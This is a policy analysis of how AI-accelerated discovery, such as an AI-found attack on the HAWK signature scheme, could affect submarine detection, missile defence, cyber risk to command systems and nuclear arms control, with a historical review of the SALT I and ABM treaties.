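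They reply that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments, reanalyse old data, replace some tests with simulations and eventually run laboratories with robots. They add that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could produce a century of progress even if medicine made none. This last reply is the least useful for arms control, because an average across fields that includes a century of progress in mathematics reveals little about progress in missiles.

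### The attack on HAWK

The best-documented case of AI suddenly invalidating a security assumption involves HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the schemes now in use, so in 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for new designs that would resist one. HAWK was one of nine designs that advanced to the third round on 14 May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

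On 28 July the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with very many dimensions. Its designers disguised a highly structured lattice with a secret transformation, assuming that an attacker could not easily recognise it as the same shape. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice until Mythos did.

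With the symmetry, an attacker can recover the key by searching for the shortest vectors in a much smaller lattice. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that the designers had considered attacks on a lattice of rank 2n, where n sets the scheme's size, while the new attack needs only dimension n/2 + 1. The work grows exponentially with dimension, so the smaller lattice greatly reduces it. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

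Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But longer keys would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the main reason to choose it.

The Anthropic researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and gave mostly organisational advice. Several copies of the model worked as a team. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

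The attack was less sudden than the dates suggest. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about it in June, so they had at least four weeks to consider their response. NIST had encouraged further analysis of HAWK's security assumptions in a report that Saarinen quotes. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Léo Ducas, one of the designers, thinks three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The attack used work by Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, and van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. If that work was independent, AI brought the discovery forward by weeks or months rather than years.

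Other specialists saw it as a turning point. Cong Ling, a cryptographer who had worked on rival attacks, told colleagues that his team had been "outpaced by AI" twice. On 25 June Ling and three co-authors had published an attack that looked far more damaging but depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen used AI to implement it in two days, with perhaps a few hundred prompts, found that one assumption failed, and published the refutation on 5 July. AI can evidently help expose false alarms as well as cause real ones, which matters if governments react to claimed breakthroughs before anyone has checked them.

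HAWK was hardly a strategic surprise by Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition. Nobody had deployed it, no defence plan depended on it, and the only major response was to drop one candidate out of nine. Cryptographers had also seen a design broken unexpectedly before AI models could do such work. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition. The money and expertise required have changed more recently. Any government and many companies could afford the $100,000 to test a design if they had access to a similar model.

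### Other results and their costs

Anthropic's second main result was a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. One of the HAWK researchers then turned to RSA, an older system whose security depends on large numbers being hard to factor. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports using Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number on 19 September. Another challenge number, RSA-260, had been factored 16 days earlier, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes the work as adapting existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* also attributes the year's factoring records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

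Saarinen used AI experiments to develop a new attack on puzzles based on McEliece, another type of encryption. Contest sponsors had labelled the puzzles by difficulty, and the highest that anyone had solved by the May 2024 deadline was number 83.

| Result | Time and cost | Why systems in use are unaffected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, 200 to 800 times faster than before | About a week to find and nearly a month to check; about $100,000 | It covers only 7 rounds, and the attacker would need 2^105 chosen messages | Anthropic |
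| Practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices | Runs in under an hour on a desktop computer | The full cipher still holds | Anthropic |
| Factoring of RSA-896 | Ten days and about 30 GPU-years | RSA-2048, the usual size, is an estimated 35 billion times harder | Eisele; *Is RSA broken?* |
| Solution of McEliece puzzle number 252 | About six minutes on a laptop, once the method existed | The method works only for certain parameters | Saarinen |

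None of these results broke a system that people rely on. At the rate of the RSA-896 run, factoring RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years. Still, Anthropic says that a year earlier its models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

Checking a discovery can take longer than making it. Anyone can test the HAWK program by running it to see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is impossible to run, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck. If it does, discoveries that a computer can confirm will arrive much faster than those that people must check.

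### Is discovery as a whole speeding up?

Companies choose which successes to publish, so a list of them cannot give a rate of discovery. The abilities of AI models are easier to measure. METR, an organisation that tests them, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of its revised estimates, reports that for recent models this length doubles about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in the earlier estimate. At the new rate, the length grows roughly tenfold a year instead of threefold.

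Epoch AI, a research institute, found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But one of its four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, progress may be fastest on the tasks that developers train for and slower elsewhere.

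Neither measure counts discoveries. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues wrote that the case for AI advancing science was growing stronger, but that there were very few measurements of its effect and no sound way to project it. Existing estimates are often personal. For example, Saarinen thinks AI made three cryptographic coding projects about five times faster.

The lack of data leaves room for extreme disagreement. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science. A model that makes good predictions from a wrong theory may let researchers keep the theory longer. This objection is most convincing in fields where prediction can substitute for understanding. It hardly applies in the case of HAWK, because a program that recovers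 secret keys is useful to an attacker whether or not anyone understands why it works.

### From computers to weapons

Pruet and colleagues list four examples of advances that could disturb deterrence: coatings that absorb radar or infrared signals, new kinds of undersea sensor, better batteries for drones, and codebreaking. Only codebreaking can be developed from an idea into a working weapon entirely on a computer. The others require someone to make a material or device, test it outside the laboratory and manufacture it in quantity.

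AI has already helped some laboratory sciences a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that scientists have used to predict more than 200 million protein structures. By some measures, these predictions replaced millions of researcher-years of experimental work. But a predicted structure is an early step towards a drug, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in drug development, where trials take time. AI has achieved less in materials science. Pruet and colleagues describe its search for high-temperature superconductors, which could make submarines easier to detect, as promising but say there has been no confirmed breakthrough.

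MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining the last century compressed into a decade, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. This assumes that industry accelerates along with science. Much of the work in the Manhattan Project went into building plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Faster physics alone would not have sped up that construction tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to speed up industry later, but factories would have to make the robots first.

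Software for existing equipment could enter use faster than new equipment. A better method of picking faint signals out of noise may need only an update to sensors that a navy already owns. That change would not show up under a treaty that counts launchers or limits the number of sensors. The navy would still have to test the method in real conditions, but would not have to wait for a factory to build anything.

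Attempts to produce scientific surprises are well funded. Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025, and think that private spending on AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Governments could therefore gain a powerful research tool without paying to develop it. How much they gain depends partly on the capacity of their laboratories and test ranges, which does not automatically grow with the supply of ideas.

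### How quickly armed forces absorb discoveries

A working device is not a military capability until armed forces have fitted it into their training, doctrine and routine. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that rapid technical change is a real but often overstated obstacle, because the speed at which armed forces absorb AI matters more for reducing nuclear risk than the speed at which AI improves. Agreements reached now would therefore cover capabilities that remain "in flux for years rather than months".

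The leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee thought that officials had enough information but did not yet believe it viscerally. According to Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, decision makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The interviewees know these institutions well, but their accounts do not measure how long adoption takes, and none claimed to be able to predict the future.

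Slow absorption delays surprises without necessarily making them rarer. Suppose laboratories make one militarily important discovery a year, and each takes eight years to reach the armed forces. Nothing changes for eight years, and then a new capability arrives every year. Slow absorption lowers the rate only if an organisation can absorb only a limited number of innovations at once, which is closer to what Danzig's comparison implies. The delay does provide warning time, which negotiators could use if they knew what was coming.

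War can also shorten the delay. Pruet and colleagues point to Ukraine, where digital operations and uncrewed systems have undermined old assumptions about whether large weapons platforms can survive. A government under threat may therefore adopt something new faster than peacetime experience suggests.

Governments can also become afraid before militaries have absorbed a new technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a common cycle in which people overrate a technology when it is new and underrate it once it works well. The declining state in the two-period model acts on how strong it expects its rival to be, and early enthusiasm could inflate that estimate long before the rival has fielded anything. The absorption argument therefore gives more reason to expect real military power to change slowly than to expect governments to stay calm.

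### Codebreaking needs less absorption

Cyber and cryptographic discoveries are the clearest exception. An attacker with a working key-recovery program needs no factory and little new doctrine. Anthropic says Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software it was tested on, and that defenders already struggle to sort, confirm and fix all the bugs AI finds.

In cryptography, slow absorption of a discovery can help the attacker, because defenders must replace a broken cipher in every system that uses it. NIST plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?*, and that schedule assumes an orderly transition. If somebody broke RSA-2048 tomorrow, many systems would stay exposed while their owners replaced it. A government that made the discovery would also have good reason to keep it secret. Pruet and colleagues note that British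 intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the type RSA belongs to, years before it appeared in the open literature.

The 2026 results only partly support this argument. They show that AI can find a serious mathematical weakness in days, but not yet in a major system that is in use. Software flaws would come closest to causing an operational surprise. They are more common, but defenders can usually patch them one at a time. An intelligence service that can read a rival's messages also needs analysts to interpret them and commanders willing to act on them, so some absorption is still necessary.

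A broken code could lead to a failed treaty only indirectly. Nuclear treaties limit things like missiles and warheads rather than codebreaking, so inspectors could find full compliance even if one side could read the other's communications. The danger is that the exposed government might doubt its ability to command its forces. Pruet and colleagues list false messages, misperception and escalation among the possible results.

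Defenders can use the same tools. Saarinen concludes optimistically that AI cannot find bugs that are not there, so repeated attacks should eventually leave stronger systems. HAWK fits this pattern, because the attack came before anyone depended on the design. Older ciphers that few experts have studied are a greater concern, and Anthropic says it has begun to audit other schemes. Cryptographers have also formed a 21-member panel to assess claimed breaks and calm false alarms. A government that learns of a weakness can replace the cipher without its rival's consent, but needs that consent to amend a treaty.

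## Could faster science undermine nuclear deterrence?

A reliable way to find submarines at sea would disturb deterrence more than almost any other discovery, because submarines carry most of America's deployed warheads and all of Britain's. To show what a sudden acceleration of science could do, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one is first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of the level planners would have expected when that submarine retired.

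### Checking the submarine calculation

If sensing advanced at ten times the old pace from 2030 to 2040, it would reach the level that the old pace would have produced in 2130. The Navy expects each boat to serve for about 42 years, so one that entered service in 2040 would retire in about 2082, some 48 years before 2130. Delays to the boat would widen this gap, because each year's delay allows sensing to make another ten years of progress at the old pace.

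The conclusion does not depend much on the factor of ten.

| Speed-up from 2030 | Level of sensing in 2040, dated by the old pace | Year when sensing reaches the level once expected for 2082 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2050 | 2056 |
| Threefold | 2060 | 2047 |
| Fivefold | 2080 | 2040 |
| Tenfold | 2130 | 2035 |

Even if progress only doubled, the sensors of 2082 would arrive while the last submarine still had 26 years to serve.

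The argument depends on the claim that a century of progress would make submarines possible to find, but nobody knows whether a century of work at the old pace would have been enough. Magnetic sensing shows the difficulty. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and engineers have long tried to use AI to separate that disturbance from noise. Superconducting detectors are exceptionally sensitive but need extreme cold, so Pruet and colleagues think a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make these detectors more practical at sea.

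A submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would have only ten times the range, even if natural magnetic noise did not mask the signal. If the range rose from one kilometre to ten, watching ten million square kilometres of ocean would take about 32,000 detectors instead of 3.2 million. Somebody would still have to build, place and maintain them.

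The example also assumes that AI speeds up only the search for submarines. AI might improve quieting, decoys and jamming as fast as it improves sensors. Submarines do have one disadvantage, because a hull lasts four decades while a navy can update its search software every year. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that engineers will always be able to improve uncrewed hunters faster than crewed submarines. "Always" seems too strong, because decoys are also cheap and uncrewed, so engineers could improve them quickly too.

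### Finding submarines

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the physical limits on detecting submarines. Seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far through it but gets distorted on the way. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings, intercepted messages and satellite images of the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface to help find them. Underwater drones could also help, but most can't operate for long, and a worldwide network would need sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

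*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that submarines could be found and tracked. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar and laser satellites, but accepts that they would reveal a submarine only temporarily. Underwater drones would then have to follow it, and they cannot yet operate well enough on their own.

Submarine forces can respond in several ways. In *US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More*, Bryan Clark recommends decoys, jamming and small drones that carry noisemakers, and expects the confusion to overwhelm the fairly small anti-submarine forces of Russia or China. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay closer to home, where their own side's sensors can protect them. If the oceans became transparent, missile submarines could even move to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal.

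Published assessments still favour submarines, especially American ones, over the forces hunting them. Stefanick (2025) concludes that hunting American missile submarines would cost an enormous amount and might not reduce the threat of retaliation. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. The Hoover Institution judges that China's search capabilities are improving but that American submarines still evade detection well. The American Columbia class will serve into the 2080s, well beyond the 20-year forecast, which is already long for a technical one.

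The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines during periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that Winter-Levy cites. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and Moscow was slow to adapt. The American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, and the two governments signed their 1972 arms control agreements in the middle of this period. A serious weakness in one part of a nuclear force can therefore last for years without ending deterrence or preventing treaties.

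### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than submarines, because the task is largely to recognise patterns in pictures and signals. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can examine. An algorithm trained on images of launchers, many taken at public parades, could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search.

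*An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) compares using AI to track military targets and leaders with the phone apps that car insurers use to learn a customer's driving habits. AI could combine data from hacked phones, satellites and drones to follow missiles, aircraft carriers or political leaders. The comparison is imperfect because a missile crew can leave its phones behind, whereas drivers choose to install the app in return for a discount.

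An attacker would have to locate every launcher deep inside hostile territory at almost the same moment. The defender can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks, drive the launchers faster or, in a crisis, attack the satellites overhead. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI, so a state far behind in the technology could still use them.

Recent wars suggest that military forces have nevertheless become easier to find. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, cites Israel's Operation Rising Lion, which significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers. It concludes that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable in the near term than the number of its weapons suggests, partly because China has concentrated on missiles in fixed silos.

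These cases are weaker evidence about nuclear war. Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, and a strike that left a nuclear state with even a few nuclear missiles would be a catastrophe for the attacker. Ukraine succeeded by smuggling drones close to airfields, a novel use of drones that owed more to covert planning than to a breakthrough in sensing.

### Missile defence

A national missile defence must detect a launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. Lalwani expects American defences to work against a single missile but to perform far worse against a barrage. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

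Decoys usually cost less than interceptors. AI could help a defender tell decoys from real warheads, but it would need reliable examples to learn from, and a rival can distort its own missile tests to spoil the data. Winter-Levy says most experts still think the attacker has the advantage.

Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to missile defence has been cost, which AI could reduce. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is uneconomical. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, it makes sense to build more of them. That would require a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price, but Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, before counting any decoys.

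Even the tenfold fall is ambitious. At two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales took about another fifth. If AI made all of that free, the companies would still pay the remaining 31 to 51 percent for production, launches and materials, so their total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut those remaining costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Some of that reduction is plausible, because production includes office work and many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. The argument also assumes that the rival's missiles do not become cheaper, which would require a large and lasting lead in AI.

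### Attacks on command systems

A state could keep all its missiles and still be unable to order their launch. The American nuclear command network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) explains that the shift from analogue to digital equipment could make the network faster and more resilient, but also creates unprecedented vulnerabilities to cyber, space and electronic attack.

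Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyberattacks have had limited strategic effects mainly because experts are scarce, and that AI will ease this shortage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a reason why attackers may benefit more than defenders. The best AI systems need a lot of computing power, and a defender may not be able to afford to check everything, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. This is a greater problem for a hospital than for a nuclear command network, because a government will spend almost whatever is necessary to protect one.

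An attacker cannot safely test its malware on the real network, because the other side might detect the test and mistake it for the start of a war. The effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored communications. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch retaliation if its leaders were dead.

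Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems and the hardest to assess. Such an attack may be more likely to cause a mistaken launch than to prevent retaliation. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation that interviewed 32 experts, warns that keeping a human in charge may not be enough if AI makes that person's information less reliable. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that leaders under stress may trust a machine over their own judgement, even though AI often sounds confident when it is wrong.

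### Four competitions in future warfare

The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines four contests that recur in all these cases: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI to exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which local commanders decide how to carry out a general order.

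ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a calculation, using a model from the time of the First World War, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones. In the best-known version of such models, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. An army outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as good to fight evenly.

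Large numbers of cheap sensors could help one side find the other's nuclear weapons, and large numbers of cheap decoys could help the other side hide them. The hider probably gains more, because the hunter has to sort through every decoy while the hider needs only a few weapons to survive. The recommendation to use deception should also help the hider, since AI that recognises a submarine's signature can help to imitate one.

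The study's assessment is preliminary and covers warfare in general rather than nuclear forces. Mission command transfers especially badly, because the nuclear equivalent of sensibly letting a tank commander improvise is letting more people launch weapons. The study is also less independent of other optimistic assessments than it looks. One of its seven authors, Edward Geist, has argued elsewhere that AI-assisted deception could offset better surveillance, and both Winter-Levy and James Fearon rely on his work.

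### Fearon's case for the survival of deterrence

Fearon makes the fullest argument that deterrence will survive, in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks AI could end the nuclear stand-off only by enabling a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither.

A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and nobody can rehearse it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says in *Columbia Submarine Fleet Production Should Be Radically Expanded* that five or more American missile submarines are on patrol at any time. If an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each of five submarines, it would have a 59 percent chance of destroying them all. If it also had to destroy 100 other targets, with a 99 percent chance for each, its chance of complete success would fall to about 22 percent.

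The chances may not be independent, though. A single new sensor that exposed one submarine might expose all five, which would bring the chance of destroying them all closer to 90 percent. This weakens the argument from complexity but not the argument from testing, because a president would still have to trust an estimate that nobody had checked in real conditions. Fearon adds that simulations cannot replace real tests, because it would be very hard to tell whether AI had made them more accurate or merely more convincing.

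The defender can also make an attack harder by building decoys, choosing patrol routes at random, and disconnecting command systems from outside networks. Geist argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate state might hide weapons near their targets in advance. Fearon admits that one can always imagine an AI that would defeat these methods too. But if we assume an AI could do anything, no policy can protect against it, so he prefers to ask what even a very capable AI could not do.

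Much depends on how much retaliation is enough to deter. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. A government that takes this view might value even a strike that missed some weapons, and better technology would then matter well before it could destroy them all.

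Moral and political restraint may matter too. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. Pimpale replies that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken restraint, but the attacker would still risk its own cities if even one enemy submarine survived.

### A run of surprises

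Fearon mostly pairs each threat with a response. If surprises arrive quickly, the next may come before the response to the last is ready. The danger then depends on how often surprises arrive and how long each takes to counter. If they arrive at random, on average r times a year, and each takes w years to counter, the share of time with at least one still uncountered is 1 − e^(−rw).

Suppose a state has submarines, mobile missiles and bombers, each of which suffers a serious surprise once every 20 years on average, and a countermeasure takes three years. Each is then vulnerable about 14 percent of the time, but all three are vulnerable together only 0.3 percent of the time. If surprises come every two years instead, each is vulnerable 78 percent of the time and all three together 47 percent. Having several kinds of weapon therefore protects a state very well against rare surprises but much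 less well against frequent ones.

These numbers overstate the danger because the attacker would also need to know about the weakness and be able to exploit it completely. But they also understate it, because the three kinds of surprise may share a cause. Pimpale's radar satellites, for example, would search for both submarines and mobile launchers.

Faster countermeasures would help as much as rarer surprises. If AI also made countermeasures ten times faster, the vulnerable periods would shrink back to 14 percent and 0.3 percent. Netting and decoys can appear within weeks, but a new class of submarine takes decades. Bracken expects no advantage to last long because rivals copy or counter it, which assumes they notice it. Winter-Levy points out that a rival could see an ocean full of new sensors or a vast missile shield under construction, but might miss a sudden improvement in the software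 that analyses existing intelligence.

Fearon therefore argues persuasively that AI will not permanently abolish nuclear deterrence, but he is less persuasive about temporary gaps in it. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that have not adapted, and that the measures taken to restore deterrence could themselves be dangerous. In his view, a planned attack would remain unlikely, and the greater risk is a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

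### What scenarios can and cannot establish

Scenarios are useful for finding hidden requirements. Pruet and colleagues' example requires a long-range detector as well as faster science, and Pimpale's requires interceptors a hundred times cheaper. Scenarios can also help identify warning signs, such as large orders for underwater drones.

Analysts cannot show how likely faster science is to undermine deterrence, because they can examine only the inventions they have thought of, and much of the evidence about real submarine detection is secret. Forecasts such as Stefanick's 20 years also draw on the past pace of science, and the surprise argument is that this pace will change. That is a reason to trust such forecasts less over long periods, but it does not make the opposite forecast true. Nobody has ruled out that AI could find every submarine, but describing that scenario does not show that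 it is likely.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders think it can do. Even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, a government that expects its rival to achieve one may act on that fear, and the commitment problem makes the rival's reassurances hard to believe.

Leaders have little reliable information to correct such errors. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes judgements of the nuclear balance as "more art than science", shaped by leaders' biases as well as their data. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) treats the difficulty of judging AI's effect on the military balance as a nuclear risk in its own right.

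A false belief is more likely to lead to an arms race. For example, Russian worries about American missile defence, along with the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, appear to have encouraged the development of Poseidon, although no American system could have stopped Russia's existing missiles. A worried state might also put its forces on higher alert, drive its mobile launchers faster or let junior officers order a launch. Each of these steps makes its forces harder to destroy but also makes an accident more likely.

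An attack is harder to explain, because a state that fears losing its deterrent in ten years usually faces a rival that can still retaliate today. Sabotaging the rival's AI projects would be less risky than a nuclear strike, and the attacker might hope to remain anonymous. Mueller also recalls that Japan launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Overconfidence is also dangerous, because a leader who wrongly believes that AI has found every enemy weapon may feel safe enough to threaten, or even to strike.

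Extra time would make both mistakes less dangerous. Pruet and colleagues note that a government is less likely to attack first if it believes it can develop a response before a new capability matters. Frelinger and Mueller therefore want the United States to develop ways of countering fast-changing AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. Reassuring a rival is harder, because Washington could hardly convince Moscow that Russian submarines are safe from US detection without revealing how well its sensors work.

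## Nuclear treaties and the weapons their drafters did not foresee

New weapons, or new uses for old ones, have caused problems for four nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. The earliest is a poor example of surprise, because the negotiators knew about the weapon and deliberately left it out.

### SALT I and multiple warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which set out the freeze, limited launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles ready to fire. Neither side could start building fixed launchers on land after 1 July, and a protocol capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The two governments could count silos and submarines by satellite, so they did without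 inspectors. The agreement let each side modernise its missiles and did not limit the number of warheads a missile could carry.

In 1965 the United States had started a program to increase that number. In August 1968 it first tested a missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which releases several warheads at separate targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a June 1972 letter in which the White House said that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. This lead helped offset a Soviet advantage in launchers. But the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973, began deploying them in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate, the American lead would have disappeared in under five years if the United States had added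 no more warheads.

MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo, destroying the 1,054 land-based missiles that the United States had would take 2,108 missiles with one warhead each, but only 264 with eight each. According to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, "a couple hundred" accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed the Minuteman force, the main American land-based missiles. The new Soviet missiles fell within the SALT I limits.

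In a State Department memo, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) forecast that without limits the Soviet Union could have 3,300 warheads capable of destroying silos by the end of the decade. Spiers wanted to ban MIRVs and explained that American sensors could help verify a ban by detecting flight tests from a distance. Once a country had finished testing, however, only intrusive inspections could show how many warheads its missiles carried. The United States ran its tests from the summer of 1968 to the summer of 1970, and talks with the Soviet Union did not open until November 1969, more than halfway through that period.

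Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to freeze both sides' programs, but President Nixon forbade him to propose a freeze. In April 1970 the United States offered a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union countered with a ban on producing and deploying them, without inspections. This would have allowed testing, so the Soviet Union could have caught up.

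An American briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), blames the Soviet counterproposal for the lack of a limit. Kieninger concludes from the archives that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, insisted on inspections because Moscow would refuse them. Kieninger's account is more convincing because Kissinger's science advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. Still, nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a sincere offer that left it behind in an important technology.

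Political considerations therefore determined what the agreement covered, and the White House misjudged only the timing. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators he was confident the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Ten months later he warned Nixon that unlimited deployment could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage.

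The two governments slowly repaired the text. In November 1974 they agreed that each could have 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and they wrote this ceiling into the SALT II treaty of 1979. To solve the counting problem, they treated every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. The United States never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, both sides still promised to respect the limits, but the United States renounced its promise in 1986. Later treaties counted more precisely. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* explains that START assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads actually on each one.

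### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The negotiators of the other May 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, tried to provide for inventions that did not exist yet. The treaty had no end date and prohibited a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which the parties later cut to one site. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, it also banned developing, testing and deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences, partly to reduce the pressure of technical change.

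Agreed Statement D, an attachment to the ABM Treaty, dealt with missile defences "based on other physical principles", such as a laser that could replace an interceptor missile. If anyone created such a system, limits on it would be "subject to discussion" under the treaty's consultation and amendment procedures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*.

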